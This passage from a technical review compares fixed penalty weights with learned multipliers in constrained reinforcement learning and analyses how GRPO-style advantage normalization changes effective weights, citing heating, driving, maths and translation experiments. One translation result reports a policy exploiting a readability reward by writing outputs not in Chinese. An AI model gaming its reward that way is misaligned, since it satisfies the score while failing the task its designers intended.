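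A designer tuning on the training scenarios would choose w = 10,000, which scored 0.2% better than the hard limit there but 3.9% worse on the unseen buildings. The loss exceeded 1% in only 6 of the 48 buildings, and it was 11.6% in Phoenix but zero in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. The planner let the temperature drift in buildings and climates where keeping a zone comfortable cost more than the penalty at this weight.

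The weight of 100,000 was safe on both sets because an exact penalty can be much larger than necessary without changing the solution. It then behaves like the hard limit, which needs no weight. The tuned weight does not always fail to transfer, however. On the competition's hidden test buildings, it and the hard limit were practically tied, at 0.01184 and 0.01185.

#### When the soft limit is better

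Chen and colleagues also estimated the shadow price of comfort. Lowering the weight from 10,000 to 3,000 on the training scenarios raised the comfort loss by 0.00147 and reduced the weighted energy and carbon cost by 0.00022. Each added unit of comfort loss therefore saved about 0.15 of that cost. The competition penalizes each unit by 0.6, about four times as much, so meeting the comfort requirement is worth the extra energy and carbon.

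They then rescored the same runs with lower comfort weights. Below about 0.15, the hard limit wastes energy on comfort that adds little to the score. At a comfort weight of 0.06, the best soft limit was 1.8% better than the hard one, and at 0.006 it was 28% better. Whether to allow violations therefore depends on how the value of meeting the requirement compares with the resources needed to meet it.

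#### Learning instead of planning

The second experiment trained neural networks with PPO, using the three set-ups introduced earlier: a fixed penalty, a learned multiplier, and projection onto the nearest action predicted to meet the requirement. The fixed penalty and the multiplier's starting value matched the competition's weights.

Losses are again in thousandths, with the comfort part in brackets:

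| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Learned multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1,200,000 | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3,000,000 | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The first three rows average three runs per method, and the last two rows average two. The tests covered one week in each of four scenarios. At 400,000 steps, total loss ranged from 33 to 52 among the projection runs alone, so the methods' ranking by total loss at that point means little. The differences in comfort loss were much clearer.

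Projection kept zones comfortable from the start, but its energy use worsened after about 1.3 million steps in both runs. Chen and his co-authors did not identify the cause, but they suggest that PPO may have credited the network's own action for results that came from the action that replaced it.

The policy trained with the fixed penalty never learned to meet the comfort requirement, even though the penalty's weight on comfort was about four times the shadow price, which gave the penalized problem the same optimum as the constrained one. The paper conjectures that a single reward shared by all zones makes it hard to see which zone caused a violation. The learned multiplier rose from 1 to between 19 and 30 within 400,000 steps, which would strengthen the signal from each violation.

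However, the experiment included only one fixed weight. The multiplier also never settled. It reached 61 and 50 in the two long runs because comfort loss in training fell below the threshold only when the simulated building was almost empty. A fixed penalty 30 times as large might have worked just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the weight has to change during training. All three networks also did much worse than the planner, scoring 0.059, 0.035 and 0.050 on the hidden test buildings, compared with 0.012 for planning with the hard limit.

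### Carrying a weight to new conditions

The problem in the heating example is general, because λ* is the slope of the trade-off curve at d and so depends on both the curve and d. If a designer doubles all rewards in the two-action example, λ* doubles from 6 to 12. Before the doubling, a weight of 7 gives the always-safe policy when applied to all cost, and the constrained optimum when applied only to cost above d. Afterward, it gives the always-fast policy in both cases. The threshold still allows the agent to go fast in 30% of runs.

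Changes in the environment also shift λ*, which fell from 6 to 5 in the earlier variant where the agent could stop. A penalty on excess cost still works after such a change if its weight is above the new λ*. A weight on all cost has no such margin, because setting it too high or too low moves the policy away from the limit.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) set its fixed multipliers separately for each environment. It tested eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and picked the one with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return. On the CarGoal task, no value met the return condition, so the paper used 0.3, which came closest.

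A threshold limits cost only in the units in which it is stated, so a limit of 0.3 collisions per trip allows more collisions per hour if trips become shorter. A limit that was easy to meet in one city may be impossible to meet in another, and a policy that met the limit in training can exceed it elsewhere. After conditions change, the designer can still use the threshold as a target and measure the policy against it, but the policy and its multiplier may need retraining.

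### The cost of tuning

Ramirez and colleagues measured the tuning effort in two small experiments. The first was the search mentioned earlier for a neural network with at least half of its parameters at zero. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the parameters active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. Five bisection steps between these values led to 0.221, which left 50.5% active, slightly over the 50% limit but within the tolerance of one percentage point.

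They say overshooting the requirement hurts performance, but their results hardly show this, because all seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly. Hitting the target precisely took seven runs, but in this task a designer could have stopped at the first coefficient that met the limit.

The second experiment shows a larger disadvantage for fixed coefficients. A classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. One set of runs used 20 values from 0 to 100 as fixed coefficients, and the other used the same values as step sizes for a learned multiplier. No fixed coefficient came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The learned multiplier reached the target with all but the five smallest step sizes,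 which changed it too slowly.

At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate, while the best fixed coefficient that met the requirement, 2.15, gave 74%. The multiplier settled at about 1.83, which falls between two neighbouring values on the grid, and Ramirez and his co-authors concede that a finer search between them might find a suitable coefficient. Their evidence is therefore that a wide range of step sizes works, while the range of good coefficients is narrow and not known in advance.

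*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports a similar advantage for a learned multiplier, which had the lowest violation rate. Small fixed multipliers such as 0.1 and 0.2 led to high violation costs. The comparison included only several fixed values, so a better one may again have fallen between them.

#### Objections to constraints

One objection is that fixed penalties are simpler, since they need one loss and no extra variables. Ramirez and his co-authors reply that a multiplier preserves most of the usual training code. In their two experiments, it added 5.2% and 1.6% to the running time, much less than a second training run would add. They agree that moderate tuning often gives an adequate result for preferences, but argue that an acceptable trade-off may not meet a non-negotiable requirement.

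Constrained training can also be hard to get right. The multiplier may oscillate, noisy batches make it fluctuate, and damping it adds more settings to tune. Defenders of constrained training reply that the penalized problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that fixing the weight only moves the difficulty into choosing it. This reply is less convincing about training dynamics, because with a fixed weight the penalized reward function stays the same throughout training, so any oscillation has to come from the learning algorithm itself.

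The last objection is that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it in use. In the heating study, for example, the comfort loss of the networks with learned multipliers kept falling in training between 1.2 and 3 million steps but rose from 0.6 to 1.6 on held-out scenarios. Ramirez and his co-authors answer that penalties don't generalize any better, and the fixed-penalty runs in the heating study support this claim.

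### Where a fixed weight fits the problem

A fixed weight on all cost is the right choice when harm has a known price. If an operator in the two-action example pays 8 units of reward per unit of cost, the always-safe policy is worth 4 and the policy with p = 0.3 is worth 5.8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.4. If the price is 5, always going fast is worth 5 and the policy with p = 0.3 is worth only 4.3. In both cases, a threshold of 0.3 makes the operator worse off, and training on r − λc with λ set to the true price gives the best policy. The price also carries over to new conditions, because it depends on what the harm costs the operator, not on how much reward must be given up to avoid it.

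A fixed weight also suits soft preferences, though choosing the weight is a matter of judgement. A designer who wants a robot to move smoothly may not know how much jerkiness is too much. Any threshold would then be as arbitrary as a weight, and it would treat a robot just inside the limit very differently from one just outside.

Fixed weights also work better when a requirement is temporarily impossible to meet. After a cold night, a building may need time to warm up, and no action brings every zone into its temperature band at once. The hard planner in the heating study needed a separate rule that minimized the violation first and the cost second, while the soft planner accepted some violation. If no policy can ever meet the limit, a learned multiplier keeps growing, which Ramirez and his co-authors consider a useful diagnostic. A fixed weight produces a policy without this warning.

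## How normalizing advantages changes the weights

A designer can choose a good weight and still train with a different one, because popular methods for training language models rescale scores before updating the policy. Subtracting an average from the scores preserves the weighted sum, but dividing them by their spread changes it. The effect of dividing depends on whether the code combines reward and cost before or after that step.

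### Group relative policy optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version of PPO without a critic. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G answers from the current policy (64 in that work) and gives each a score S. The advantage of answer i is:

A_i = (S_i − S̄) / σ_S

Here S̄ and σ_S are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. The group mean replaces the critic's estimate of how well the policy does on the prompt.

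If answer i has total reward R_i and total cost C_i, its weighted score is S_i = R_i − λC_i. Centring, which means subtracting the group mean, keeps the two parts separate:

S_i − S̄ = (R_i − R̄) − λ(C_i − C̄)

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that centring is the same, up to a factor of G/(G − 1), as subtracting the average score of the other answers in the group from each answer's score. Subtracting this average adds no bias because the other answers are independent of the one being scored. Before any clipping, centring alone therefore gives, on average, (G − 1)/G times the policy gradient of r − λc.

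*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends centring alone, in a method it calls Dr. GRPO. The method also omits GRPO's step of dividing each answer's loss by the answer's length, a step that weakens the penalty on each token of a long bad answer.

### Why the divisor matters

The divisor depends on the weight and on the group:

σ_S² = σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λCov(R, C)

Within one group, the division scales all centred scores by the same positive number, so one unit of cost still offsets λ units of reward. But the divisor differs between groups, and training adds up the updates from many groups.

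This happens even with a single reward. If a fraction q of the answers in a group is right, the standard deviation σ is √(q(1 − q)). With eight answers, σ is 0.33 if one is right and 0.5 if four are, so dividing by σ raises the first group's weight relative to the second's by a factor of 1.5. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) describe the three methods as different uses of σ. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. In the training runs of *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the average of 1/σ was 2.84 on hard prompts and 2.43 on easy ones.

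The difference may not matter much in short runs with one reward. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 with Dr. GRPO, compared with 0.526 with the standard method.

With a cost, the division can change which policy training favours. In the earlier example, the fast action gains 8 on half of the prompts and 4 on the rest, for a cost of 1. Suppose that the network can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. At λ = 5, going fast is worth 3 more than being safe on half of the prompts and 1 less on the others, so the weighted sum favours going fast. After the division, the two kinds of prompt produce updates of equal size in opposite directions, which cancel on average. The same happens at every λ between 4 and 8.

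GRPO applies its KL penalty outside the advantage, so the division can also undo the smooth response to λ that such a penalty normally gives. In the two-action example, the weighted scores differ by 6 − λ, and the division keeps only the sign of this difference. The update therefore pushes toward the fast action as hard at λ = 5.9 as at λ = 0.

### Effective weights

To see how much reward and cost each contribute, write Z_R and Z_C for the reward and cost of an answer after centring and dividing each by its own standard deviation. The GRPO advantage is then:

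A = (σ_R/σ_S)Z_R − (λσ_C/σ_S)Z_C

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* derives these coefficients and calls them effective weights. The weight on standardized cost is λσ_C/σ_S, which can be far from λ.

The clearest case is a group in which all answers earn the same reward. The centred score is then −λ(C_i − C̄), and its standard deviation is λσ_C, so:

A_i = −(C_i − C̄)/σ_C

When all answers in a group have the same reward, the weight cancels, so λ = 0.01 gives the same update as λ = 1, while λ = 0 gives no update. Code usually adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only when λσ_C is about as small as that constant. Similarly, if all answers have the same cost, the advantage is (R_i − R̄)/σ_R, however little weight the designer puts on reward.

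#### The sensitivity theorem

The paper also works out how the update responds when the multiplier changes. Let N_R be the group's average of (R_i − R̄) times the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and let N_C be the same average for cost. For a fixed group, the unclipped update and its derivative are:

g = (N_R − λN_C)/σ_S

dg/dλ = −N_C/σ_S + (N_R − λN_C)Cov(S, C)/σ_S³

The first term of the derivative is the intended effect, a stronger penalty on cost, and the second comes from the change in the divisor. If all answers earn the same reward, the two terms cancel, so raising the multiplier has no effect.

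The theorem covers several constraints. Its weights on reward and costs are positive and sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others even without any division. The paper argues that the shared divisor also changes how much the reward and the other constraints contribute relative to each other. This happens when training averages over groups whose divisors respond differently, but not within a single group, where the extra term is a multiple of the current update and only changes its length. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the shared divisor preserves the relative weights of the raw rewards.

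### Standardizing reward and cost separately

The alternative is to standardize reward and cost separately and weight them afterwards:

A = Z_R − λZ_C

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for several rewards with equal weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added adjustable weights and a final normalization over the whole batch. Constrained GRPO, the method in the paper above, uses learned multipliers instead.

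For a fixed group, the update now changes by −N_C/σ_C per unit of λ, whatever λ is. If all answers earn the same reward, the advantage is −λZ_C, so a weight of 0.01 has a hundredth of the effect of a weight of 1. But the method departs from the Lagrangian in another way, because reward and cost have different divisors:

| Method | Weight on raw reward | Weight on raw cost | Reward that offsets one unit of cost |
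|---|---|---|---|
| Centring alone | 1 | λ | λ |
| Combine, then standardize | 1/σ_S | λ/σ_S | λ |
| Standardize, then combine | 1/σ_R | λ/σ_C | λσ_R/σ_C |

In the two-action example, the reward varies six times as much as the cost, so after normalization the policy switches from fast to safe at λ = 1 instead of λ = 6. An operator who would give up 5 units of reward to avoid one unit of cost should always go fast, but setting λ = 5 would produce the always-safe policy.

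A learned multiplier can correct for the change of units but not for differences between prompts. In the example with gains of 8 and 4, every prompt switches actions at λ = 1, because the division removes the size of the gain. If both kinds of prompt start with the same chance of the fast action, training changes that chance equally for both. With an average cost limit of 0.3 and a reward of 4 for the safe action, the policy's average reward is then at most 5.8. Taking the fast action on 60% of the high-gain prompts and none of the others would meet the same limit and give an average reward of 6.4.

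The weight on raw cost also changes as violations become rarer. If the cost is 1 for a violation and half of 16 answers violate the rule, σ_C is 0.5 and the weight is 2λ. If only one answer violates it, the weight is 4.1λ. A designer may welcome a stronger reaction to rare violations, but the weighted sum r − λc keeps the weight fixed at λ.

A small group shows how the three methods can disagree about the same answers. At λ = 1:

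| Answer | Reward | Cost | Centring alone | Combine, then standardize | Standardize, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | −1.41 | −0.52 |

Answers 1 and 2 have the same weighted score, but separate standardization makes answer 1 less likely and answer 2 more likely. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that this can happen in general and presents it as an advantage because the update retains information that the sum discards. For a designer who wants to maximize r − λc, it is an error. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* acknowledges that its method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, but defends the method as making training more stable.

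### The lava experiment

The effective weights help explain the earlier lava experiment, in which the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and each group contained eight episodes. When the agent reached the goal in all eight or in none, the episodes differed only in their lava penalties. Combined standardization then gave even a lava weight of 0.01 its full effect.

The paper argues that the gradual response under separate standardization better reflects the intended meaning of the weights, but a sharp drop in lava visits at a weight of 0.01 could be correct. If the goal is worth the same however long the route, a lava-free route maximizes the exact weighted sum at every positive weight. Testing centring alone would have helped to settle this, but the experiment compared only the two kinds of standardization.

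The agents trained with combined standardization also reached the goal less often. This is stronger evidence of a problem, because at a weight of 0.01 the goal is worth crossing many lava tiles.

Results were similar with learned multipliers. The agent also had to keep a battery charged, and the limits on lava visits and low battery were both 1%. Combined standardization drove both rates close to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate standardization, the rates rose toward their limits and results varied less across the five runs. A multiplier that falls toward zero can relax a constraint only if the update weakens too, and combined standardization prevents that whenever the rewards in a group are equal.

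### Driving

The paper's driving test used a model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path from camera images. Stage 1 of the benchmark uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic scenes in which the car has to recover from a bad position. The score combines progress and comfort, but falls to zero for any scene in which the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or breaks a traffic light rule. Constrained GRPO maximized a measure of progress and comfort while requiring 99% compliance with the first three of these rules.

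| Training method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, combined | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal fixed weights, separate | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Tuned fixed weights, combined | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Tuned fixed weights, separate | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Learned multipliers, combined | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Learned multipliers, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

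Separate standardization scored higher than combined standardization in all six comparisons. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a critic, scored higher still on stage 2. All the fixed-weight runs ended with lower scores than the starting model, but they covered only two sets of weights, so better ones may exist.

The training curves show why combined standardization did worse. The multiplier for staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on progress fell almost to zero, but progress kept rising for much of training and compliance never reached 99%. A likely reason is that in many groups all 16 planned paths complied or all 16 failed, so differences in progress determined the whole update. With separate standardization, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps while progress fell, as expected from the multipliers. But the learned constraint didn't hold on new scenes,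 where only 92.8% of the paths in the stage 1 tests stayed in the drivable area.

### Mathematics problems

The last test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The objective was to keep answers short, subject to limits on how often they could be wrong, have the wrong format or fail to give an integer. The required rate of correct answers was 75% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 90% for the 3-billion model and 95% for the 7-billion model. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average length in tokens in brackets:

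| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |
| GDPO | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| Constrained GRPO, combined | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |

The version with separate standardization was the most accurate at the two smaller sizes, and PPO-Lagrangian was slightly ahead at the largest. GDPO's answers at the largest size were shorter, but far more of them were wrong. GDPO had no correctness threshold, so this comparison also reflects the difference between constraints and fixed weights.

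None of the models reached the required rate of correct answers on the test problems. According to the paper, all of them met it in training, and performance shifted slightly on new problems. Calling the shift slight seems too mild for the largest model with combined standardization, which fell 22 percentage points short.

### Differences in scale

Ichihara and colleagues instead object that GRPO lets rewards with a large spread dominate those with a small one. For uncorrelated rewards, they show that the correlation between one reward and the GRPO advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing each reward separately before summing makes both correlations 0.71.

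Any weighted sum gives more influence to a term that varies more, and weights exist partly to correct this imbalance. Dividing by the group's spread does not cause it. The correlations are the same with centring alone, because multiplying all the advantages in a group by a positive number doesn't change a correlation.

Their translation experiments support this reading. They trained models to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A model based on Llama found that it could score well on readability without writing Chinese:

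| Method | Outputs not in Chinese | With a penalty for other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| Centring alone | 70.7% | 1.2% |
| Separate standardization | 5.6% | 0.6% |

Centring alone failed as badly as GRPO, and correcting the reward fixed most of the problem for both. In an English-to-Japanese test, Ichihara and colleagues also estimated each reward's mean and spread once, on older data, and kept them fixed. This worked almost as well as standardizing within every group, and they conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing each group. Fixed scales keep the relative weights of the rewards the same for every prompt. But the means and spreads differed between kinds of text, which they say makes learning unstable.

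In another experiment, the model was trained to score well on a reward model that tends to give long answers higher scores, while keeping its answers close to a reference length. Separate standardization left both scores near those of the starting model. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when both goals matter, but a method that learned nothing would have produced the same result. They also note that equal weights may be unsuitable when priorities differ, as with safety and style.

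### Distinct advantages and weights that fail

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO erases differences between answers. Suppose two answers are scored on two rewards, and each reward is 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Standardizing each reward separately and adding the results gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. Centring alone also distinguishes the two cases, giving 0.5 and 1.

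They nevertheless reject centring alone, partly because it produces fewer distinct advantage values in larger groups. That is a weak argument against it for anyone who wants the weighted sum, since answers with equal weighted scores should get equal advantages. Their experiment on tool use is more of a challenge. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1:

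| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Centring alone | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With centring alone, the model never learned the format. GRPO keeps the same relative weights within each group, so the difference must come from the size of the updates. GRPO's division may have strengthened the format signal in groups where all answers were equally correct. The runs also used settings designed for GRPO, which may not suit centring alone because removing the divisor changes the size of every step. Preserving the weights therefore does not guarantee good training, though centring alone might still work after tuning.

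Even with separate standardization, the weights did not reliably control behaviour. In a test on mathematics, one reward was for correct answers and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, with either GRPO or GDPO. Only lowering it to 0.25 clearly increased that rate. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, and that the gradients of conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

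Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers, which made the effect of varying the weight steadier. On a set of hard competition problems, the GDPO model's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The weight also no longer cancels when every answer is wrong, because all the answers then get a length reward of 0 and the group produces no update.

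GDPO's last step divides all advantages in the batch by the same number. Unlike dividing each group's advantages by a separate number, this changes only the size of the combined reward-and-cost update, not its direction. The step could therefore also be applied to advantages that have only been centred, without changing the exchange rate λ. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, removing this step occasionally made training fail.

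### Later work

*Two is better than one* (2026) compared the two orders of standardization while keeping the overall size of the advantages about equal. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, separate standardization kept its peak accuracy, while combined standardization peaked early and then declined. This suggests that the order matters, not just the step size, but the test doesn't show which order follows the designer's weights.

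Hu and colleagues instead keep the centred weighted sum and change only the divisor. They replace the covariances in σ_S² with correlations, which do not depend on scale. For one reward and one cost with correlation ρ, the advantage becomes:

A_i = (S_i − S̄) / √(2 − 2ρ)

The divisor no longer contains λ. If all answers earn the same reward, the method leaves the reward out of the divisor. The divisor is then 1, and the update is proportional to λ, as it should be.

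In programming tests at four model sizes, the method's average accuracy was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than GRPO's, and it was also higher than GDPO's at each size. The weights were fixed, so these tests don't show how the method would work with a learned multiplier.

This method's divisor still varies between prompts, and it becomes very small when reward and cost rise together. In the two-action example, ρ is exactly 1, so the divisor is only the small constant that prevents division by zero, and the advantages become very large unless λ is exactly 6. Designers usually set a cost limit because reward rises with cost, so they would need a larger constant or a cap on the advantages to use this method for constrained training.
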